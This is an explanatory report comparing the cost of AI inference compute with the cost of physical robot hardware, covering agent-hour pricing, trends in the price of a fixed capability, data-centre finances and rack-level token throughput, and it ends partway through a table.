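# Inference Compute and Physical Hardware as Costs of Deploying Advanced AI

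## The two costs and how to compare them

Advanced AI systems run on computer chips. For physical work, they also need a machine to control, such as a humanoid robot or a car. Both the chips and the machine cost money to buy and operate. Forecasts of how fast AI could take over physical work depend on the relative cost of the two, which varies widely between jobs.

A coding agent is at one extreme. In this kind of program, a language model reads a software project, writes changes, runs the tests and tries again, sometimes for hours. Each pass uses tokens, the units of text, image or action data that a model reads or writes. Quartz (2026) cites a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab which found that agentic coding uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code. Because the agent has no body, nearly all of its running cost is for AI chips, apart from an ordinary computer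 to run the tests.

The humanoid warehouse robot Digit, by comparison, needs chips but also legs, arms, motors, a battery and somebody to repair it. At a site that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 totes there, by GXO's count (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Its maker, Agility, gave prices for the next version in a stock-market filing: about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 to deploy it and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or roughly $400,000 over five years (Crowe, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, 2026). The list has no separate line for running the model.

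### Machines that think and machines that act

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Training a model is a one-time fixed cost, while inference costs something every time anyone uses the model. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats this distinction as basic to the economics of AI. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) notes separate rates for input and output tokens.

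The chips that do this work are called accelerators, and they specialise in doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 on its release in 2022, and an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

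The important distinction when comparing a coding agent with a warehouse robot is between machines that do the computing and machines that act physically. People often describe this contrast as "compute versus hardware", where compute means computing power, but compute also depends on physical hardware, including accelerators, servers, buildings and electrical substations. A typical data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment needs $38 billion upfront, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

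One reason to keep the two costs separate is that they may fall at different speeds. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on automated manufacturing, estimates that AI chips double their calculations per dollar about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. (Epoch AI puts the chip figure nearer two and a half years.) For robots, the essay's guess is a doubling every one to four years, so they might improve as fast as chips or half as fast.

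Inference compute and hardware costs are harder to separate when the model runs on a chip in the robot itself, which is called onboard inference. Offloaded inference instead runs the model on chips elsewhere, over a network. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared the two approaches for four models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Each model ran on a small chip of the kind robots carry, and then on larger GPUs in a nearby server, reached over Wi-Fi. The server cut the delay to as little as about a third, even counting time spent on the network. Onboard inference can also shorten a robot's operating time by as much as 45%, because the chip drains the battery.

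Onboard and shared chips also differ financially, because an onboard chip is idle whenever its robot is, while a shared chip can serve another robot. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) examines the equivalent choice for self-driving vehicles and finds that sharing favours fleets whose vehicles work a small or moderate part of the day. A fleet that is always busy gains less, since its onboard chips are rarely idle.

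### The hourly cost formula

Thinking machines and acting machines become comparable once each has a cost per hour of useful work:

> hourly cost = price / (lifetime in years × 8,760 × utilisation) + maintenance + energy + human supervision

A year has 8,760 hours. Utilisation is the share of hours in which a machine does useful work, so the denominator is the number of useful hours in the machine's life. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Navin Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) describes much the same calculation for robots, and adds software and the cost of fitting the robot into a workplace. For chips, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) adds up depreciation, power and maintenance.

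Here is the first term for a cheap robot and a data-centre GPU. Every input is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to work with.

| | Robot | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $25,000 | $50,000 installed |
| Lifetime | 3 years | 5 years |
| Utilisation | 50% | 70% |
| Useful hours over its life | 13,140 | 30,660 |
| Price per useful hour | $1.90 | $1.63 |

"Installed" means that the $50,000 covers the chip and its share of the server, the network and the building. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* warns that chip prices alone leave out these other substantial costs. The 70% figure for the GPU has some support, since Epoch AI uses 71%, an average of four estimates, in its cost model of a large American data centre.

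The robot's 50% is much less certain. Agility's planning model assumes that its Digit robot works 120 hours a week, which is 71% of all hours and about 31,000 hours over five years. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing, points out that these hours come from a model and that no customer has yet published price, working hours, human interventions and savings for the same project. All the Digits at customer sites have together logged a little over 65,000 hours, roughly the planned working life of two robots.

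A $400,000 robot costs about $13 an hour if it works 120 hours a week, $20 if it works two ordinary shifts, and $40 if it works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year. Agility compares the robot with a worker who costs about $30 an hour including benefits, so by Chaddha and Minevich's estimate a buyer saves money only if the robot works more than 2,700 hours a year. Leasing costs more. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculates that a leased Digit costs about $17 an hour at 120 hours a week and about $51 at 40 hours a week.

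The remaining terms of the formula are small for the GPU but can be large for the robot. A chip drawing one kilowatt, plus 14% for cooling and other overheads, uses less than 10 cents of electricity an hour at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model. All the running costs of the gigawatt data centre are about $0.9 billion a year, out of a total annual cost of around $8.5 billion once the purchase price is spread over time. The robot uses even less electricity, about 3 cents an hour according to Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* But Todd also allows a third of the purchase price every year for maintenance, which would raise the hourly cost of the $25,000 robot from $1.90 to nearly $3.80.

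Supervision also adds to the cost. If one person at $30.50 an hour, Agility's figure for a worker, watches over ten robots, that adds $3.05 to each robot's hourly cost, more than the hourly cost of its body. With one supervisor for every two robots, it would add about $15, and cheap motors or chips would do little to make the robots economical.

The formula ignores the cost of capital, which makes long-lived machines look cheaper than they are. Epoch AI counts 24% of a server's price as a cost each year, whereas dividing the price evenly over five years gives 20%. At 24%, the GPU costs $1.96 an hour. The formula also depends on how long equipment lasts, which is uncertain. In the same model, the data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

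It also gives the cost to an owner, which can be far below what a customer pays. *Beyond Benchmarks* estimates $0.79 an hour to own and run an A800, an older Nvidia chip, when cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 an hour to rent comparable computing power.

An hour of robot work may not equal an hour of human work. JPMorgan estimates, according to Chaddha and Minevich, that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person, so the same work costs about twice a robot's hourly cost. Humanoids also compete with simpler machines. In parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations reach around 1,000 picks an hour, while specialised sorting robots reach 1,300 to nearly 3,000, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

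Published robot costs differ largely because they include different items. The consultancy Roland Berger's widely quoted $2 an hour covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan's figure is $10 to $12 an hour. Figures reported for early industrial deployments are above $35 an hour, which accounts for low utilisation and a good deal of human supervision.

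With the two machines in the table, a working robot that uses one whole GPU costs $1.90 an hour for its body and $1.63 for inference, close enough that a small change in any assumption would reverse the order. If ten robots can share the GPU, inference falls to 16 cents an hour for each and hardly matters. If one robot needs two GPUs, inference costs $3.26 an hour, more than the body. Which cost is larger therefore depends on how many robots one GPU can serve, and that number depends on the size of the model and how often each robot needs a new decision.

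### Larger, costlier to start, or scarcer

The cost that is larger per hour may not be the one that requires more capital upfront. Take 100 of the robots above, each working half the time and using one full GPU while it works. On average 50 are active, so a shared pool running at 70% utilisation needs about 71 GPUs. The robots cost $2.5 million and the GPUs about $3.6 million, but the robots cost slightly more per hour because they wear out sooner and are idle for more of their lives.

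Price is a poor guide to which input will run short first. In early 2026, companies trying to rent GPUs faced high prices and almost no availability, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes. A robot company that spent a twentieth of its budget on chips would have had as much trouble finding them as one that spent its whole budget on them. Shortages can also occur further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an accelerator, as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. Scarcity raises prices, so hourly cost partly reflects it. But a new factory takes years to build, and until it opens, higher prices mostly determine who gets the existing supply.

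The hourly sum excludes the development costs of training a model and collecting data for it. A company pays these once per model, however many agents or robots use it. This omission is serious for a small fleet. Crowe reports that Agility made an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on sales of $1.8 million, which an hourly rate for Digit would not show.

The main answers disagree less than they seem to because they address different questions. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, expect most capital to go into robots and factories. Todd expects inference to make up most of the hourly cost at first, then become negligible as algorithms improve. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow, and calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth much.

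## A software agent that needs no body

The hourly cost of a coding or research agent is the cost of inference plus the cost of the time people spend directing it and checking its work. Sellers post a price per token. The price of a finished task is that price multiplied by all the tokens the agent used, including those from failed attempts. The price of an agent-hour, one hour of continuous work by one agent, depends on how fast the agent uses tokens. Only the hourly price can be compared directly with a wage or the hourly cost of a robot, and sellers rarely publish it.

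### What an agent-hour costs

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that tracks the prices of AI coding tools, knows of only one worked example from a vendor. In it, Anthropic prices an hour of coding with its model Claude Opus 4.7 at $0.705, for 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The blog post *AI Benefits* gives list prices for the previous version, Opus 4.6: $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The same rates reproduce Anthropic's total, once the 8 cents an hour that Anthropic charges for hosting a session goes in:

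> 50,000 × $5 per million + 15,000 × $25 per million + $0.08 = $0.25 + $0.375 + $0.08 = $0.705

An agent working alone uses far more tokens than that in an hour, because a language model keeps no memory between calls. At every step, the software around the model resends the whole history (the instructions, the files the agent has opened, and the results of each test). Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 300 of them generated by the model, and that the agent takes 100 steps in an hour. By the end, the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) tokens, or about 5 million.

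At full price those 5 million tokens cost $25. But most of them are repeats, and sellers typically charge a tenth of the list price for repeated text because they can store the results of processing it the first time (called caching).

| One hour at Opus prices | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example, with the 8-cent fee | $0.25 | $0.38 | $0.71 |
| 100 steps, no caching | $25.25 | $0.75 | $26.00 |
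| 100 steps, with caching | $2.98 | $0.75 | $3.73 |

An engineer who costs an employer $200,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $100 an hour. An hour of the agent's work with caching costs less than 4% of that. It also costs well below the $13 an hour for a Digit robot that works 120 hours a week. Anthropic's fast mode, at six times the standard rates, would raise the agent's cost to about $22 an hour.

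The most advanced users seem to pay more than this, judging by OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 agent-hours per person per day.

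Dividing $600 by 25 gives $24 an hour, which is too low because $600 is a median and 25 is an average, which a few heavy users pull up. If the top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 each a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day even if everyone else uses nothing. An agent-hour then costs at least $38. If usage instead follows a lognormal curve (a common shape for data with a few very large values) through OpenAI's two figures, the average is about $3,800 a day and an agent-hour costs about $150. Either way, an agent-hour costs at least ten times as much as in the Opus example, and could cost more than an hour of the engineer's time. OpenAI's researchers probably use more expensive models, and their agents may take more steps per hour or start other agents.

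An agent-hour is also not equivalent to an hour of an engineer's work. An agent may finish in minutes what takes a person a day, or it may fail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 25% of the complex coding tasks that involve inference systems. If an attempt costs $40, each success costs about $87 at a 46% success rate and $160 at a 25% success rate.

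Human time adds to both figures. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Fifteen minutes of the engineer's time costs $25, nearly seven times the inference cost of the cached hour. Supervision can therefore cost more than tokens for cheap agents, as it can for cheap robots.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

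*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on one such test, GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. This drop is steeper than average, since a 13-fold annual fall would reduce the cost only 47-fold in 18 months.

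Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* how Epoch AI made the estimate. Epoch AI took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, and measured how fast that cost fell. Because the cost is per question, the estimate reflects both cheaper tokens and models that need fewer of them. That cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles.

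The decline can also be uneven within one benchmark. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A company that budgets for a smooth 13-fold decline could wait a year for a saving and then get it all at once.

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also describes the declines as unequal across tasks. The age of a capability seems to explain part of the spread. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly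 charge a premium before competition removes it. A trend measured over a capability's first few months will therefore be much steeper than one measured for an older capability. The early 2025 estimates also tracked the price of tokens, so they missed changes in how many tokens a model needs for each question.

Other estimates at fixed performance are both lower and higher than 13-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses Epoch AI's benchmark data to estimate a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. It also cites work showing that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a harder one. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, uses costs per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds a 30-fold fall over the previous year.

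*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following the same product from month to month. By that method, AI prices fell only about 10% a year. But the posted price of an existing model rarely changes much, and most of the saving comes from switching to a new one. Zhu therefore estimated each model's ability from 4,605 benchmark scores and found that prices at equal ability fell 52% a year.

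Much of the gap between a 2-fold and a 13-fold fall probably comes from which models' prices each method tracks. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value. A buyer who always switches to the best deal would see a fall closer to Epoch AI's figure. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it shifts the annual price change by two-thirds of the measured fall.

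Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of rate. An agent-hour that costs $38 today would cost about $3 in a year at Epoch AI's rate and about $18 at Zhu's. Both forecasts assume the buyer is satisfied with today's level of ability.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A buyer who is satisfied with year-old ability may therefore soon pay only for the card and its electricity, regardless of what AI companies charge.

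### Why bills rise anyway

Most buyers move on to more capable models. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, while the price of a fixed level of ability fell. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for every token. Zhu finds that the extra tokens cancelled out the fall in token prices, so the price of a completed task stopped falling.

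Agents use even more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study behind the 1,000-fold figure for agentic coding, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 real problems from software projects. Each model used the same agent software, OpenHands, and tried each problem four times without human help. On average, an agent used 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a model having a conversation about code.

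Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching, because the agent rereads the same history over and over, as in the 100-step example. Input accounts for 80% of the cached bill in that example. Cutting the price of output tokens alone would save the buyer little.

Spending more did not reliably improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. At $5 per million, 1.5 million input tokens cost $7.50 without caching and 75 cents with full caching.

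Such costs are hard to budget for. The most expensive attempt at a problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest by the same model, and in extreme cases attempts differed 30-fold in tokens. The researchers also asked the models to predict their usage before starting. The predictions correlated weakly or moderately with the actual totals, with a highest correlation of 0.39, where 1 is perfect. All the models underestimated their usage.

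A user can also run more agents. The median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. That use came to $600 a day by August, and $2,400 a day in the update OpenAI published in November. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day is $600,000 a year, three times the cost of the $200,000 engineer. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

The growth extends beyond research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* compares use of Codex, the company's coding agent, in November 2025 and June 2026. The median number of output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. At the 99th percentile, users ran agents for more than 60 hours a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents working around the clock.

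The Jevons paradox occurs when a resource becomes cheaper to use and total spending on it rises. CatalystNeuro expects this for AI, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile, such as reading every paper on a topic. For spending to rise while prices fall 13-fold, usage has to grow more than 13-fold, as it easily has at OpenAI. Emberson measures this growth at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply the bill by 4,096, taking the median researcher from $2,400 to almost $10 million a day. Growth will have to slow well before then, if only because there are not enough chips.

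OpenAI is an extreme case, because its researchers work on AI, have early access to new models and do not pay for their own usage. *AI Benefits* quotes an older figure from Anthropic's documentation, which put the average cost of its coding agent for ordinary users at $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12. The median OpenAI researcher now uses 400 times that average.

### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

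AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. This horizon has grown exponentially for years. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the usual graphs leave out what the work costs.

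Ord's "hourly cost" is the price of getting an agent to do work that would take a person an hour, however long the agent takes. Suppose an agent today can do one-hour tasks for $10 each, and the length of task it can handle, its time horizon, triples every year. In three years it can do 27-hour tasks. If the cost of its longest task also triples every year, that task will cost $270, which is still $10 per human hour. But if the cost grows sixfold a year, the task will cost $2,160, or $80 per human hour, even though the time horizon is the same. In that case, agents could eventually do work that nobody would pay them to do, and their economic effect would lag behind their time horizon.

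There are reasons to take the possibility seriously. By Ord's figures, models grew about 4,000-fold in size over seven years and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, although large efficiency gains pushed costs down. Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are "rising exponentially". Longer tasks may also cost more per hour because agents reread their history. If the 100-step agent continues for a second hour and nothing shortens its history, that hour costs $8.72 with caching, compared with $3.73 for the first. Agent software can limit the increase by summarising or discarding old material.

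A reply based on METR's data reaches the opposite conclusion. It divides the cost of each AI run by the cost of having a person do the same task. For tasks at each model's time horizon, this ratio did not rise across successive frontier models. Among completed tasks, longer ones did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. When the analysis capped AI spending at one thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. For an engineer paid $100 an hour, that cap is about $3 for each hour the engineer would need.

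One objection to the comparison of completed tasks is that it leaves out failures, which can be expensive. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested generally used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The spending cap is stronger evidence against Ord because it excludes the expensive successes that the argument is about. If expensive runs were driving progress, a tight cap should have slowed the trend noticeably.

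The Stanford data also suggest that the time a task takes a person is only a loose guide to what it costs to run an agent on it. Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer correlated only modestly (0.32) with the number of tokens agents used. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Few of the problems would take a person more than four hours, so the study provides little evidence about tasks that last days or weeks.

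Ord has also argued that harder problems need more computation each time a model runs, which would keep inference expensive. In a reply summarised in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts that the hardest problems cost more at first but disputes that they stay expensive. On FrontierMath, one model needed 43 million tokens for a score that a later model reached with 5 million.

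The two positions are compatible if the first users of a new ability pay much more than later users. They then differ on how long it takes for the price to fall. Suppose an agent can do a task today for ten times what a person would charge. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the Epoch AI rate, the agent becomes cheaper than the person in about 11 months, compared with a little over three years at Zhu's rate.

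### What list prices leave out

Two sellers with the same list price can charge different amounts for the same work because their models may divide text into different numbers of tokens. Opus 4.7's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, according to Digital Applied. At an unchanged $5 per million tokens, that is equivalent to a price of up to $6.75. Discounts can lower the price. A customer who uses caching and also accepts delayed results through batch processing can pay as little as a twentieth of the list price for input.

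Subscriptions hide the cost further. Someone with a $200-a-month plan who runs the 100-step agent for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, uses about $660 of inference at list prices. The seller loses about $20 a month on this customer if serving the model costs a third of the list price, but makes about $130 if it costs a tenth. *AI Benefits* treats the $6 a day in Anthropic's documentation as what Anthropic spends to serve a developer, but the figure appears to be usage at list prices, so the real cost is probably lower.

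Investor subsidies may also explain part of the price decline. In a comment on the article by Roodman and Bye, a reader named Nils Lehr objected that AI companies make large losses, and that the curve would be much flatter if it counted them. Subsidies could make the level of prices misleading, but they explain the speed of the decline less well. A company that goes from breaking even to charging half of its costs has halved its price only once, while at Epoch AI's rate, prices halve roughly every quarter. To explain most of the trend, subsidies would have to cover a larger share of costs every quarter.

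OpenAI's internal figures have the same limitation. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, notes that usage valued at list prices does not measure what the company pays to run its agents. Owning the chips makes each agent-hour cheaper, but running agents on them still takes computing power away from other uses. In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so other work would probably use the chips if researchers' agents did not.

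### Compute in the developers' budgets

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

Staff costs are small compared with compute costs. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million. At Anthropic's ratio, a staff of 5,000 would bring in $70 billion. Even if each employee cost $1 million a year, the total would be $5 billion, an eighth of the annual compute bill.

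The $40 billion has to cover training and research experiments as well as inference. The cost of an agent-hour should include only the chips that run finished models.

Agents make the two kinds of spending harder to separate. The tokens a customer's agent uses to fix a bug are part of the cost of serving that customer, but an OpenAI researcher's agent may use the same kind of inference to fix a training program for the next model. At $2,400 a day for the median researcher, inference for research is becoming a significant expense.

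## The world's AI chips and how many agents they can run

Many of the chips that Anthropic uses are in an Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that by October 2026 the site had the computing power of 818,000 H100s. Its equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, and the whole site cost about $39.3 billion. In March, when two fewer buildings were operating, the site had the computing power of 686,000 H100s, its equipment could draw 910 megawatts, and it had cost $34.5 billion.

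For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking put New Carlisle first in the world in early November. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, may since have overtaken it, because Epoch AI elsewhere lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts.

Epoch AI bases its estimates for New Carlisle on satellite images, permits and press reports, along with assumptions such as that a building starts operating some months after its roof is finished. Amazon has confirmed part of the total. In October 2025 the head of its cloud business said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which Epoch AI counts as 300,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion compares only how fast the chips calculate, not their memory, which matters a great deal for agents.

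### Where the money goes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides its standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt into $26 billion for servers and the network between them, and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At New Carlisle the split looks like this:

| | Total | Per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26.9 billion | $32,900 |
| Building, land and utility works | $12.4 billion | $15,200 |
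| Whole site | $39.3 billion | $48,000 |

The $48,000 is close to the $50,000 installed price in the earlier GPU example. Running the site's equipment at full power for a year would use about $760 million of electricity at the earlier price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 2% of the purchase price.

Company accounts suggest that buildings can take a larger share. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that IT equipment made up 57% of a recent $68 billion increase in Microsoft's physical assets, and buildings made up 39%. A company expanding quickly may pay for buildings well before it fills them.

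Because Epoch AI uses a fixed price per watt, its estimate of the price of computing falls only as chips become more energy-efficient. The next phase at New Carlisle, due in early 2028 with Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips, would add 928,000 H100-equivalents for $33.6 billion, or about $36,000 each. That is a quarter less per H100-equivalent than the site has cost so far.

Inside the chip, most of the money goes to memory. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the parts of their AI chips:

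| Share of component spending | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies, which do the calculating | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging, which joins logic and memory | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts, such as power delivery | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Each component's share of spending is uncertain. Memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in all the cost estimates shift it in the same direction. But the rise fits the design of recent chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has 76% more memory than the H100 it replaced.

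These are the costs of making the chips. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, they leave out items such as network switches, ordinary processors, cooling and the building. They also exclude the profit that a designer such as Nvidia adds to the price. If memory became 50% more expensive, the components would cost about 32% more, but the price of a finished data centre would rise by much less.

### How fast one rack can produce tokens

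The number of agents these chips can serve depends on how many tokens they produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) calculates this from the hardware's specifications. It assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model about as capable as GPT-5 was on its release in August 2025.

The basic unit is a rack of 72 linked GPUs. A GB200 rack can do 720 PFLOP/s (720 thousand trillion calculations per second) with 4-bit numbers. It holds 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can move 576 terabytes a second between that memory and the processors. The language model Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes.

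At every stage, the chips have to do calculations and also move data. They can do both at once, so Epoch AI assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

> time = max(time to calculate, time to move data)

Take a request with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel. They store intermediate results for each token in a "KV cache", so that they need not process the prompt again for every word of the answer. The calculation time is:

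> time to calculate = prompt length × users × (2 × active weights / speed at 4 bits + attention calculations / speed at 8 bits)

Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. For one user's 8,000 tokens, the 32 billion weights therefore require 8,000 × 2 × 32 billion = 512 trillion calculations, which take the rack about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, raises the time to about 1 millisecond.

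Moving the 500 gigabytes of weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack does this once for all the users it is serving together. With 500 users, calculation limits the speed of prefill because it takes 500 milliseconds, while data movement takes about 1 millisecond.

The second stage, decoding, produces the answer one token at a time. For every token, the rack has to load all the weights again, along with each user's cache. Over 1,000 tokens, the weights take 868 milliseconds and the cache about half a millisecond per user:

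> time to move data = 868 ms + 0.5 ms × users

The calculations for a single token are quick, so the limit here is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. The 868 milliseconds are the same for one user or 500, so companies process many requests in a batch.

While decoding keeps the memory busy, the processors have time to spare. A technique called chunked prefill uses that time to start on the next batch of prompts. The two stages then overlap, and a whole cycle takes:

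> time per batch = max(1.5 ms × users, 869 ms + 0.5 ms × users)

> output tokens per second = 1,000 × users / time per batch

The table gives the results of these formulas for different batch sizes. The last column uses the earlier figure of $1.63 an hour for a GPU, or $117 an hour for the rack.

| Users served together | Time per batch | Tokens per second, rack | Tokens per second, each user | GPU cost per million output tokens |
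|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 | $28 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 | $0.30 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 | $0.05 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 | $0.05 |

Serving 100 users at once instead of one cuts the cost per token almost 100-fold and barely slows anyone down. Above 869 users, the rack's computing speed limits its total output, so adding more users only makes each one wait longer.

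Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly triples decoding speed for a given number of users. The whole request becomes only 1.6 to 2 times faster, because prefill does not speed up. The technique stops helping once the chips' computing speed is the limit.

### Checking the formulas against real racks

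Real hardware does not reach its advertised speeds. To correct for this, Epoch AI used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' independent benchmark of chips running AI models. Epoch AI compared the delays measured in 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6, with the delays the formulas predicted.

The formulas overestimated performance about fivefold on average, although the error was smaller for the runs with the highest output. Epoch AI then adjusted three numbers to fit the runs. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. This estimate is an extrapolation, because even the largest run used far fewer than the 72 chips in a full rack.

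By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. Together they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates their total output for three lengths of prompt, each with an answer of 1,000 tokens:

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all racks | Average per rack | GPU cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
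| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 417,000 | $0.08 |
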